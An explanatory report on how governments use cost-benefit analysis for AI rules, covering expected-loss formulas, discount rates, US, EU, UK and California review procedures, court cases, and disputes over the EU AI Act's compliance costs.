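# Producing AI risk estimates for regulatory impact assessment and cost-benefit analysis

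## What an impact assessment is and what it asks of a risk estimate

An impact assessment is a government's written comparison of a proposed rule with its alternatives, including making no rule. In the United States, officials call it a regulatory impact analysis. It usually centers on a cost-benefit analysis, which compares all the gains and losses from a decision, in money where possible. Governments have assessed rules on car safety and air pollution this way for decades. They now face the same task for rules on artificial intelligence (AI), where the harms range from everyday fraud to catastrophes that have never happened.

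### Why governments assess rules, and how they use the result

Firms bear the cost of a safety rule immediately, but nobody sees the accidents it prevents. An impact assessment compares the costs and benefits in writing so that decision-makers can consider both. The OECD, a group of mostly high-income countries, says that publishing the evidence makes officials more accountable, and that an assessment can also help them defend a decision not to intervene in a market. All OECD members have adopted some form of the practice, and all have found it hard to carry out. According to the OECD, an assessment at a minimum defines the problem and the objective, describes the proposal and its alternatives, analyzes benefits and costs, identifies a preferred option, and explains how the government will monitor the results.

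The American version goes back to 1981, when President Reagan ordered agencies to regulate only if the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. President Clinton's 1993 order, which still governs federal rulemaking, directs agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify as well (McCabe 2026, *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). The agency that wants the rule writes the analysis. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, oversees the process and issues the guidance (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The main guidance document is Circular A-4. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' primer on the circular, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, instructs agencies to regulate only if the benefits justify the costs, and to choose the alternative with the largest net benefits unless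 a statute requires something else.

A statute or a president can set aside the results of a cost-benefit analysis. The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), so the cost-benefit analysis of an air rule is separate from the legal test the rule has to pass. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that since January 2025 the Trump administration has told agencies to repeal or cut back rules according to whether a statute requires them, whatever the benefits and costs.

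In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health gains from cutting smog and fine particles. Mondaq reports that the agency's stated reason was that the old figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. McCabe, who reviewed clean-air rules at the EPA under President Obama, objects that decision-makers now have no clear way to weigh health against compliance costs. Anyone preparing estimates of AI harm faces both problems. A benefit with no money value is left out of totals that still include the costs, but opponents have a reason to reject a figure that is more exact than the evidence behind it.

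### The terms of the comparison

Every figure in an assessment measures a difference from the *baseline*, which is what would happen without the rule, including safeguards that firms would adopt anyway and laws already in force. The baseline is a forecast, so analysts have to allow for growth and changes in the market. They then compare several *alternatives* with the baseline. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs wants at least three alternatives (the preferred option, a stricter one and a milder one) and suggests considering gentler tools such as disclosure, insurance requirements or changes in liability.

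*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. If a company faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion and a 10 percent chance of losing $50 million, its expected loss is $10 million plus $5 million, or $15 million a year.

When the harm is death, analysts use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. US agencies use roughly that figure, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The federal primer, which reflects older practice, gives a range of $5 million to $9 million. The primer also warns against shortening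 the term to "value of life", since the VSL measures what people would pay for a small change in risk, not what any particular person's life is worth.

The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which analysts reduce future gains and losses to *present values*, their worth today. At a rate *r*, a sum *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. The primer tells agencies to run their figures at 3 percent, close to the long-run return on government debt, and again at 7 percent, the average return on private capital. For effects on later generations, it allows an extra calculation at 1 to 3 percent. A loss of $100 billion fifty years from now has a present value of about $23 billion at 3 percent and about $3.4 billion at 7 percent. Present value depends on when a loss occurs, which is one reason a forecast of disaster needs a date. The *net benefit* of a rule is the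 present value of its benefits minus the present value of its costs.

### The core formula, worked on an airbag rule

For a single harm, the benefit of a rule in one year is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it:

**yearly benefit = (baseline probability × baseline loss) − (probability under the rule × loss under the rule)**

Take a rule that requires driver airbags, with round, invented numbers. Without an airbag, a car has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a serious frontal crash, and 5 percent of such crashes kill the driver. At a VSL of $10 million, and counting only drivers' deaths, the average loss per crash is $500,000. An airbag does nothing to prevent the crash, so the probability stays at 1 in 1,000. It does cut the driver's chance of dying from 5 percent to 4 percent, which brings the average loss down to $400,000. The yearly benefit per car is then:

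(0.001 × $500,000) − (0.001 × $400,000) = $500 − $400 = $100

If the airbag costs $400 and the car lasts ten years, ten yearly benefits of $100 have a present value of $853 at 3 percent and $702 at 7 percent. The net benefit per car is $453 or $302, so the rule passes the cost-benefit test at both rates. A speed limit could produce the same $100 yearly benefit by making the crash itself less likely.

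*Cost-effectiveness analysis* uses the same facts but leaves out the VSL. Over ten years the airbag lowers the driver's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 for $400, which comes to $4 million per death avoided, before discounting. If a seat-belt reminder avoided deaths at $1 million each, it would rank higher. Analysts can rank measures this way whenever the measures share an outcome, without putting a dollar value on that outcome. But they cannot learn from the ranking whether either device is worth buying. To decide that, they have to compare the device's cost per death avoided with what people would pay to avoid a death, which is cost-benefit analysis.

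Airbags were harder to assess in practice, mainly because of the baseline. By the time Congress ordered a mandate in 1991, manufacturers had begun fitting airbags in response to demand, according to the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. Suppose that manufacturers would have put airbags in 90 percent of new cars without a mandate. In a market of 10 million new cars a year, the rule then changes only 1 million of them, and its first-year benefit is $100 million, not the $1 billion an analyst would get by crediting the rule with every airbag. The rule's cost shrinks in the same proportion. Forecasting the effect of airbags also required a forecast of seat belt use, because 72 percent of the 3,148 people whom airbags had saved by the late 1990s, by the government's estimate, were not wearing a seat belt. Some early airbags also injured or killed the people they were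 meant to protect, especially women and children, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acknowledges. An assessment has to subtract such harms, which the federal primer calls countervailing risks.

Car safety researchers can work this out because they have many crashes to study. NHTSA starts from its records of road deaths, takes its published estimate of how well each safety technology works, and calculates how many more people would have died in cars without any of them. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) then separates the equipment that manufacturers supplied voluntarily from the equipment that federal standards brought about. From 1968 to 2019, the standards accounted for 56 percent of the costs and 63 percent of the net benefits. The ratio of benefits to costs depended heavily on which losses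 the analysts counted. For the same cars and crashes in 2019, it was 23 to 1 if they included lost quality of life and 5 to 1 if they counted only economic losses.

### Four inputs, and why a bare probability is not enough

An agency needs four things from risk research to fill in the formula for any rule. The first three are a **defined harm** (such as the death of a driver in a frontal crash), the **probability** of that harm in a given period under the baseline, and a **money value** for the loss. The fourth is an **effect size**, which is how much the rule lowers the probability or severity of the harm compared with the baseline. In the airbag example, this was the drop from 5 percent to 4 percent.

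Now take a hypothetical rule that requires the developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities before release, at a cost of $500 million a year. A researcher tells the agency that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next fifty years is 5 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 0.1 percent a year. The agency still cannot say whether the rule is worth its cost, because the same 5 percent is compatible with all of these results:

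| What "catastrophe" means | Loss at $10 million per death | Expected loss per year | Share of the probability the rule removes | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event that kills 10,000 people | $100 billion | $100 million | One-tenth | $10 million |
| An event that kills 10 million people | $100 trillion | $100 billion | One-tenth | $10 billion |
| An event that kills 10 million people | $100 trillion | $100 billion | One-thousandth | $100 million |

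The rule's benefit is less than its cost on the first and third lines of the table and twenty times its cost on the second. If the researcher had meant 5 percent within ten years, every benefit would be about five times larger, and the one on the third line would roughly equal the cost.

So a bare "5 percent" supplies at most one input, the probability, and only if the outcome and the period it covers are defined. The researcher may also have assumed that governments will regulate AI. In that case the 5 percent already includes the effect of rules like this one, and the baseline probability is higher but unstated.

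A small probability can still justify a large expense. In work described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the economist Chad Jones argues that even a 1 percent risk from AI would warrant action that is "economically large and meaningful". But the value of a particular rule depends on how much it reduces the risk, and a rule that made no difference would be worth nothing however high the risk was. At a VSL of $10 million, eliminating a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person at risk, while lowering that chance to 0.9 percent is worth $10,000.

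### Why AI is a hard case

Estimates of effect size are probably the scarcest input. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) note that nobody knows how well legal and policy measures would work against catastrophic AI risks. To identify the most promising measures, they ran a Delphi study, questioning 24 US experts in several structured rounds. This is reasonable when there are no events to count, but expert judgment is much weaker evidence than NHTSA's crash records.

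The lack of past events also makes it difficult to define the harm. In finance or public health, analysts know at least some of what can go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many possible harms from the most advanced AI systems have neither occurred nor been "meaningfully imagined", and that a complete list cannot be compiled. An expected loss summed over an incomplete list excludes some possible harms.

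AI also changes quickly, which makes the baseline uncertain. In the airbag calculation, analysts could assume that a car would keep working in much the same way for ten years, but an agency drafting an AI rule has to guess what the models will be able to do, and what precautions their developers will take, by the time the rule applies. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest treating such a rule as an investment that the government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in. On that view, the freedom to change course has its own value, which a single calculation at the start would leave out.

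The size of the possible losses is also a problem. The VSL comes from what people will pay for small changes in their own risk, and multiplying it by millions of deaths, as the table above does, applies it far outside the choices it was based on. Gibson and Tang conclude that AI rules do not easily fit standard cost-benefit analysis, because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be close to existential. They look instead to methods such as break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unknown quantity must be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs, and they favor erring on the side of caution.

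Others see less wrong with the standard method. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that the method has played little part in managing catastrophic risk mainly for procedural reasons. This is partly right, because agencies write these analyses for rules they propose, so a danger that no agency proposes to regulate will not get one. But better procedures would not produce the missing inputs. A rough probability and a very large loss can justify spending more on catastrophic risk in general, but an agency defending a particular AI rule also has to show how much of the risk that rule would remove.

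## What the rules in the US, the EU, the UK and California require

The testing rule in the earlier example, at $500 million a year, would need a full impact assessment in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and California. In all four, officials insist on a cost figure for a large rule, but they are more willing to accept a description of the harm it prevents if the agency explains why it has not quantified it.

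### The $100 million test and White House review

President Clinton's 1993 order, Executive Order 12866, sets the strictest requirements for rules likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, counting both costs and benefits. For such a rule, the agency must assess its proposal and the feasible alternatives, quantifying their effects as far as it can. Rules that are "significant" for other reasons, such as raising novel legal or policy issues, need only a shorter assessment. A low-cost AI rule could easily fall into that group. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump restored it to $100 million in January 2025.

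The agency sends its draft and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which normally has up to 90 days to review them. OIRA can return a rule because its analysis is weak, with a letter explaining the problems. The order requires that benefits "justify" costs, and OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) repeats this wording. The requirement is looser than one that benefits exceed costs, because it lets an agency rely partly on benefits it can only describe.

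For decades, this review did not cover agencies that Congress had made partly independent of the president, such as the Federal Trade Commission. A February 2025 executive order extended it to them. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, note that the change had long had bipartisan support.

Executive Order 14192, of January 31, 2025, also requires an agency that issues a new rule, as far as the law permits, to identify ten existing rules for repeal and offset the new rule's costs with the savings. The requirement doesn't depend on the new rule's benefits, so an agency issuing the testing rule would have to find $500 million a year in savings elsewhere, however large a catastrophe the rule might prevent.

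The Department of Transportation, whose highway safety agency regulates self-driving cars, wrote the ten-for-one requirement into its own procedures in April 2026. According to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026), the department must now include with each rule either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned determination that the expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary. It may also adopt a rule that fails the cost-benefit test if it explains why.

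### Which version of Circular A-4 is in force

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force again. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced it in November 2023 with a version that applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 1, 2025. At the end of January 2025, Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke the new version and restore the 2003 one.

Robinson dates the rescission to January 2025, the month of the order, while Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, date it to February. Both accounts agree that the 2003 text applies again, and Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still described it as the operative guidance in February 2026. The archived White House page *Regulatory Matters* can easily mislead anyone looking up the rules, because it still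 labels the 2003 text "superseded and rescinded".

The same page lists a 2020 OMB memo on regulating AI applications. In it, OMB told agencies to weigh the full costs and benefits to society before regulating, and warned them against holding AI to a standard so high that the public could not enjoy its benefits. The memo covered AI products in ordinary use and gave no method for estimating catastrophic risk.

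The 2023 text is still useful as a record of what OMB's economists thought needed changing. *Circular A-4* (Hay and Xie, 2023) lists revisions on subjects including discount rates, uncertainty, the scope of analysis and the distribution of gains and losses. A future administration could restore some of these revisions.

### Official discount rates

The 2003 circular used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. According to Cordes, the 7 percent rate dates from 1992, when OMB lowered an earlier default of 10 percent. The 2023 version replaced both rates with a single default of 2 percent and added a schedule of declining rates for distant effects. The National Law Review reports that the scheduled rate was 2.0 percent for effects up to 2079 and declined to 1.1 percent for effects between 2164 and 2172.

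Uncertainty about the right discount rate leads to a schedule of rates that falls over time. For example, a loss of $100 billion in 150 years has a present value of about $5.1 billion at 2 percent and $4 million at 7 percent. If the two rates are equally likely to be correct, the average present value is about $2.6 billion. A single rate of about 2.5 percent, well below the midpoint of 4.5 percent, gives the same result. The further away the loss, the closer this equivalent rate is to the lowest rate the analyst considers possible.

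Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, accepted that the research gave this approach some support but warned that the exact schedule depends heavily on the assumed spread of rates. He also objected to the draft's default of 1.7 percent. He argued that the figure was falsely precise and that OMB had drawn it from years when central banks were holding interest rates down. He preferred 3 percent, with 2 percent as a low case and 4 or 5 percent as a high one, but OMB settled on 2 percent as the default.

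The European Commission sets its rate in its Better Regulation Toolbox, a manual for officials, and the UK Treasury sets one in the Green Book, its guide to appraising policies and projects. The choice of rate changes the present value of a $100 billion loss fifty years from now by a factor of almost fifteen:

| Guidance | Rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 text (in force) | 7% | $3.4 billion |
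| US, 2003 text (in force) | 3% | $23 billion |
| US, 2023 text (rescinded) | 2% | $37 billion |
| EU Toolbox, 2023 edition | 3% | $23 billion |
| UK Green Book, 2022 edition, standard | 3.5%, then 3% after 30 years | $20 billion |
| UK Green Book, 2022 edition, risks to health and life | 1.5%, then 1.29% after 30 years | $50 billion |

The UK's standard discount rate of 3.5 percent includes an allowance for catastrophe. Its formula is *r* = *ρ* + *μg*, where *g* is long-run growth in consumption per person (2 percent), *μ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer (1.0), and *ρ* is the preference for having things sooner (1.5 percent). The Green Book splits *ρ* into 0.5 percent for impatience and 1 percent for the risk of an event that wipes out or radically alters the returns from a policy. Earlier editions gave major wars, natural disasters and technological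 obsolescence as examples, so the 1 percent is not a forecast of human extinction. But an analyst who uses the rate for an AI rule discounts the benefits partly because of a hazard that the rule might reduce.

### Whose losses count, and effects with no number

Under both versions of Circular A-4, an analysis should cover a period long enough to capture all the important effects of a rule. According to Febrizio and colleagues, the 2023 version added that this period should start when the rule begins to have effects, even if that is far in the future. An analysis under either version can therefore include a harm expected in 2070.

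The versions differ more on geography. Under the 2003 text, the main analysis covers people living in the United States, and agencies report effects on others separately. The 2023 text allowed a global count in some cases. This difference can determine whether the benefits of a rule to prevent AI catastrophe exceed its costs. In the earlier example, a rule that removed one-tenth of the chance of an event killing 10 million people was worth $10 billion a year. If those deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, about 4 percent would be American. The benefit in the main analysis would then fall to about $400 million, less than the rule's $500 million cost. Cordes suggests that agencies keep foreign benefits separate but estimate what Americans would pay to secure them, probably less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit abroad.

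Under the 2003 text, agencies that can't quantify an effect must explain why and describe the effect in words. They can also add a break-even calculation. The 2023 text kept this approach in stronger terms. OMB warned that a monetary total with important gaps doesn't adequately summarize a rule's effects, and told agencies to display a table of the unquantified effects prominently. It also cautioned against ranking rules by the ratio of benefits to costs. A rule that costs $1 million and returns $10 million has a higher ratio than one that costs $500 million and returns $1 billion, but the second rule has a larger net benefit to society.

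### Uncertainty, catastrophic risk and the quality of evidence

Under the 2003 text, agencies must provide a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for any rule with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, calculates the net benefit many times with values drawn from those distributions, and reports the mean or median along with high and low percentiles. For rules between $100 million and $1 billion, OMB accepts simpler methods, such as changing one assumption at a time and showing the effect on the result.

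The testing rule's cost alone would not put it over the $1 billion line. If an agency claimed $10 billion a year in benefits from avoided deaths, the rule would cross that line, and the agency would have to supply one probability distribution for the chance of catastrophe and another for the rule's effect.

Neither version of the circular has a chapter on catastrophic risk, so an analyst has to work from more general passages. The 2003 text helps by allowing an agency to present separate scenarios without probabilities when the science is too uncertain to support them, and by recognizing structured questioning of experts as a way to fill gaps in a formal analysis. Its general instruction to assume that society is neutral toward risk is less helpful, because it makes a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion count the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. An agency can depart from this assumption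 if it explains its reasons. OMB's 2023 text gave more guidance on how to allow for aversion to risk.

The Information Quality Act of 2000 applies to rules of any size. Under OMB's guidelines for the act, information that agencies publish must be objective and useful. If the information is likely to have a clear and substantial effect on policy, qualified outsiders should be able to reproduce the analysis. For risks to health and safety, the guidelines point agencies to a standard from drinking-water law, which calls for a central estimate with upper and lower bounds. People affected by the information can ask the agency to correct it. Courts have generally refused to let them sue under the act over a refusal, but the request and the agency's reply can come up again when someone challenges the rule itself.

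OMB also requires outside peer review of influential scientific work, with stricter requirements for assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year. An estimate of AI risk supporting the testing rule would probably qualify. A researcher whose probability rests on private judgment or a developer's confidential data is likely to have difficulty in peer review, because outsiders cannot check how the researcher arrived at the number.

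### What courts ask of an agency's numbers

Executive Order 12866 creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can sue an agency for violating it. People who challenge a rule in court rely instead on the statute that authorizes the rule and on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which judges set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The impact assessment is part of the record that the judges read, so an error in it can lead them to set aside the rule.

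The leading case is *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Congress had told the EPA to regulate certain power plants if doing so was "appropriate and necessary", and the agency decided that it could ignore cost at that stage. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a rule doing much more harm than good could not be appropriate. Graham and Noe trace how lower courts have extended the idea:

- In *Mexican Gulf Fishing* (2023), an appeals court struck down a fisheries rule because its slight benefits bore no rational relationship to its costs in money and privacy.
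- In a 2026 case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, a Texas court threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger filings that had tripled compliance costs. The commission had not shown that the benefits were in reasonable proportion to those costs, and had not properly considered lighter alternatives.

Graham and Noe argue that *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, makes cost-benefit analysis close to obligatory unless a statute forbids it. Both worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush, and they acknowledge that this may influence their view. The case law is more mixed than their account implies. In *Michigan* itself, the justices declined to require a formal analysis that puts a money value on every advantage and disadvantage. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), they held that agencies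 have no general duty to commission their own empirical studies. Four of the strictest rulings Graham and Noe cite also come from federal courts in Texas or the appeals court above them, and challengers can often arrange to bring their cases there.

Agencies can therefore defend a benefit without quantifying it, but they have to show their reasoning and answer their critics. In another Chamber of Commerce case, from 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission said it could not quantify the effects of a rule on share buybacks. Business groups had suggested ways to do it, and the appeals court ruled against the commission for failing to respond properly. An agency that calls the probability of AI catastrophe unknowable could face the same problem, because a commenter can submit published estimates and the agency would have to explain why it rejected them.

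Judges defer more to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric* (1983), a case about the long-term storage of nuclear waste, the Supreme Court called for the greatest deference when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. An agency with technical experts in AI could invoke that precedent, but it is less clear whether an agency without them could.

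### The European Union

The European Commission proposes almost all EU legislation and assesses its own proposals. Under a 2016 agreement with the European Parliament and the Council, the body of national ministers, it must assess any initiative likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. The EU has no equivalent of the $100 million test, and officials decide case by case what counts as significant. The Better Regulation Guidelines, last reissued in 2021, set out the procedure, and the Toolbox describes the methods.

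Under the proportionality principle in the EU treaties, a law may not go further than its objective requires, so an assessment has to show why a milder measure would fail. The Guidelines also apply the principle to the analysis itself, so that officials spend more effort on proposals with larger or more contested effects. Officials should quantify effects wherever that is feasible and proportionate, and otherwise describe them and explain why they are not quantified. They have less latitude with costs, because under the "one in, one out" policy the Commission aims to offset new administrative burdens by removing old ones, which it can do only if officials estimate those burdens in euros.

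The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and outside experts, reads every draft assessment and gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations, or a negative one. It can object to a vague problem definition, a missing alternative or an unsupported estimate. Officials must revise and resubmit the draft after a negative opinion. If they receive a second negative opinion, the proposal can go forward only if a Commission vice-president backs it.

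The Commission can waive an assessment when it considers a proposal urgent. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration because the Commission had rushed several proposals without following its own procedures. The legal consequences of skipping an assessment are small. In a 2019 case over a firearms directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a missing assessment did not invalidate the law because the legislators had enough other information.

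### The United Kingdom

British officials follow two sets of guidance. The Green Book explains how to value costs and benefits, and the Better Regulation Framework determines which regulations need an assessment and who checks it. Under the framework issued in September 2023, departments must calculate a rule's average annual direct net cost to business. If the result is a net cost or saving of more than £10 million, the department must submit its analysis to the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent group of experts. Smaller measures need only a proportionate assessment, which the department approves itself.

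The cost to business is therefore the only figure a department must produce. Under the Green Book, departments should put a money value on other effects where this is feasible and worth the effort, and otherwise describe them clearly. A 2025 Treasury review found that officials had been relying too heavily on benefit-cost ratios.

The committee examines the case for acting, the range of options and the reasons for the preferred one. It can rate an assessment "not fit for purpose", but it cannot stop the measure. Ministers may still go ahead and defend their choice in Parliament, where opponents can cite the published rating.

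### California

California state agencies must prepare a standardized regulatory impact assessment for any "major" regulation. A regulation is major if its economic impact on the state's businesses and individuals exceeds $50 million in any twelve-month period up to a year after full implementation. A Californian version of the testing rule would have ten times the impact needed to meet that threshold. The state's privacy agency has prepared such an assessment for rules that cover automated decision-making.

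The required analysis mainly covers the state economy. The agency must estimate the effects on jobs, the creation and closure of businesses, investment, incentives to innovate, and how well Californian firms can compete with those elsewhere, and it usually does so with a model of the whole state economy. It must also cover benefits to health, safety and quality of life, but it can describe them without numbers when it has no sound way to quantify them. The analysis could therefore easily include detailed estimates of job losses but only a brief description of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

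California's Department of Finance comments on the assessment but has no veto, and the agency has to respond to the comments publicly. The Office of Administrative Law can reject the finished regulation if the file doesn't meet the state's procedural requirements, and a court can strike the regulation down later.

### AI measures that escape assessment

All four systems apply to rules that officials write. Much AI policy takes other forms.

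The largest gap is in legislators' own bills. California requires standardized assessments from agencies, not the legislature, so SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, passed without one. Committee staff estimated what the bill would cost the state government but did not have to estimate the harm it would prevent. In the US Congress, the Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's effect on the federal budget and flags large costs to companies and states, but does not produce a matching estimate of benefits. In the EU, Parliament and the Council can rewrite a proposal after the Commission has assessed it. They added the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models during negotiations, so the Commission's original assessment did not cover the part of the law most concerned with catastrophic risk.

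Voluntary accords between governments and AI companies also need no assessment, because they create no legal duty. Their costs and effects can still be substantial, particularly if companies expect binding rules to follow.

Executive Order 12866 exempts military and foreign-affairs rules, but it still covers rules on importing or exporting non-defense goods, which would include most export controls on commercial AI chips. However, Congress has exempted those controls from public comment and from ordinary challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the Commerce Department can issue one without answering objections to its numbers or defending them in court.

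### A review built to restrain agencies

Inaction also goes unassessed, a procedural fault that Livermore's proposal for the Institute for Law & AI is meant to fix. Courts, Congress, the White House, interest groups and recent accidents all influence which rules an agency writes, but nobody formally assesses which unwritten rule would do the most good. Judges will not overturn a rule on the ground that the agency should have spent its time on a more valuable one.

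A review that can only stop or amend proposals does nothing when an agency fails to propose a worthwhile rule. Livermore says agencies are sometimes overzealous and sometimes passive, depending on their politics and resources. For catastrophic risks, among which he includes advanced AI, he thinks passivity is much more likely. He calls it a caricature to assume that agencies regulate as much as they can, proposing every worthwhile rule along with many bad ones that reviewers then remove.

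Livermore's remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review led by OIRA. OIRA staff and a group drawn from other agencies would list the major risks, invite public comment, and look for measures whose benefits justify their costs. They could recommend research funding or new legislation as well as rules. After an initial effort to clear the backlog, they would update the list regularly. Livermore concedes that OIRA is already overstretched and would need more money from Congress.

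He cites two precedents. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA's administrator, John Graham, who also wrote with Noe on regulatory review, sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take up promising measures. In one, Graham pressed the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labeling trans fats, which it did in 2003. Under President Obama, OIRA had agencies review their existing rules for candidates to revise. The letters are the better precedent for catastrophic risk, because the Obama-era review mostly produced cost savings from existing rules. But the letters concerned hazards with good data and an agency already in charge, whereas for AI, OIRA would often have no obvious agency to write to.

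Anyone may petition an agency to make a rule, and if the agency refuses, a court may require it to defend the refusal. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court found that the EPA had authority over greenhouse gases, began with such a petition. The petitioners relied on the Clean Air Act, which was broad enough to cover the harm. A petition on catastrophic AI risk would also need an existing statute that covers such risks, and the ten-for-one order gives agencies another reason to refuse it.

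## What published assessments of AI rules have quantified

The EU, the UK and California have each published a full assessment of rules that cover AI. In all three, officials estimated companies' compliance costs in money but described most of the harm in words. The results differ mainly because officials priced different benefits. British officials priced only one small benefit, and their preferred policy came out £351 million worse than doing nothing. California's rules appeared to produce benefits worth many times their costs, because officials there included a very large estimate for avoided cybercrime.

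### The EU's cost for each AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the proposed AI Act in April. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Most of the assessment's cost figures come from the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, wrote with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

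The Commission estimated costs per AI application. According to the cost summary in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a business would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, for a total one-off cost of €9,000 to €14,500. Recurring costs would add €5,000 to €8,000. Each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time staff to enforce the law, and the EU would need five.

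The Commission expected fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, but it did not put a matching euro figure on these benefits. The board gave a negative opinion on a draft of the assessment, which the Commission revised before publication.

### The dispute over the AI Act's total cost

Calculating a total from a cost per application requires an estimate of how many applications the law will cover. In July 2021, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* In it, Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, put the cost at €31 billion over five years, much more than the Commission's figures suggested. He also calculated that a small business with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000.

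The €400,000 comes almost entirely from the requirement that providers of high-risk AI have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. CEPS had estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The high setup figure plus one year of maintenance is €401,400. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, applied this cost to an average small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 percent. Its yearly profit of €1 million would fall by 40 percent.

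CEPS (2021) replied that a firm bears the full cost only if it does not already have a quality management system, and that the system also serves the firm's later products. Commission staff left the cost out altogether. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they considered it "misleading" to include because most companies that make AI systems already had such procedures.

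The baseline problem is the same as with airbags that manufacturers would have fitted anyway. A medical device maker probably already has a quality management system, but a start-up selling hiring software probably does not. If 80 percent of providers already had one, the average setup cost across all providers would be about €52,000, using the midpoint of the CEPS range. The Commission's zero and Mueller's €400,000 would both be poor estimates of that average, although €400,000 could be right for the start-up.

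The other disagreement was over how many systems were high-risk. The supporting study put compliance at 17 percent of AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The law would add 17 percent to total AI spending if all of it went to high-risk systems, but only 1.7 percent if a tenth did. Mueller told a reporter that the debate depended on this share. British officials, citing the supporting study, gave a range of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for 2025, while Mueller's total averaged about €6 billion a year.

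Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, found that the Commission and its supporting study give different costs for the same law, because the Commission used the study as its main source but left out some of its cost categories. They add that Mueller seems to have missed this. British officials later used the study for their own assessment and arrived at £37,000 per high-risk system after adjusting for UK wages, roughly three to five times the Commission's one-off cost. Anyone who cites "the EU's estimate" therefore has to say which document it comes from and whether it includes the quality management system.

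Neither side had a figure for the harm the Act would prevent, so they could not have calculated whether the Act was worth it even if they had agreed on the total cost.

### Rules that Brussels added and rules that it postponed

The 2021 assessment is of little use for estimating the cost of regulating the most capable models, because it predates the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under the 2016 agreement on EU lawmaking, Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate. It is unclear whether either did so for these duties. The per-application figures cannot be used instead, because a single model can be part of thousands of applications, and testing it for dangerous abilities involves different work from documenting a hiring tool. An agency estimating the cost of the $500 million testing rule would therefore need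 new figures.

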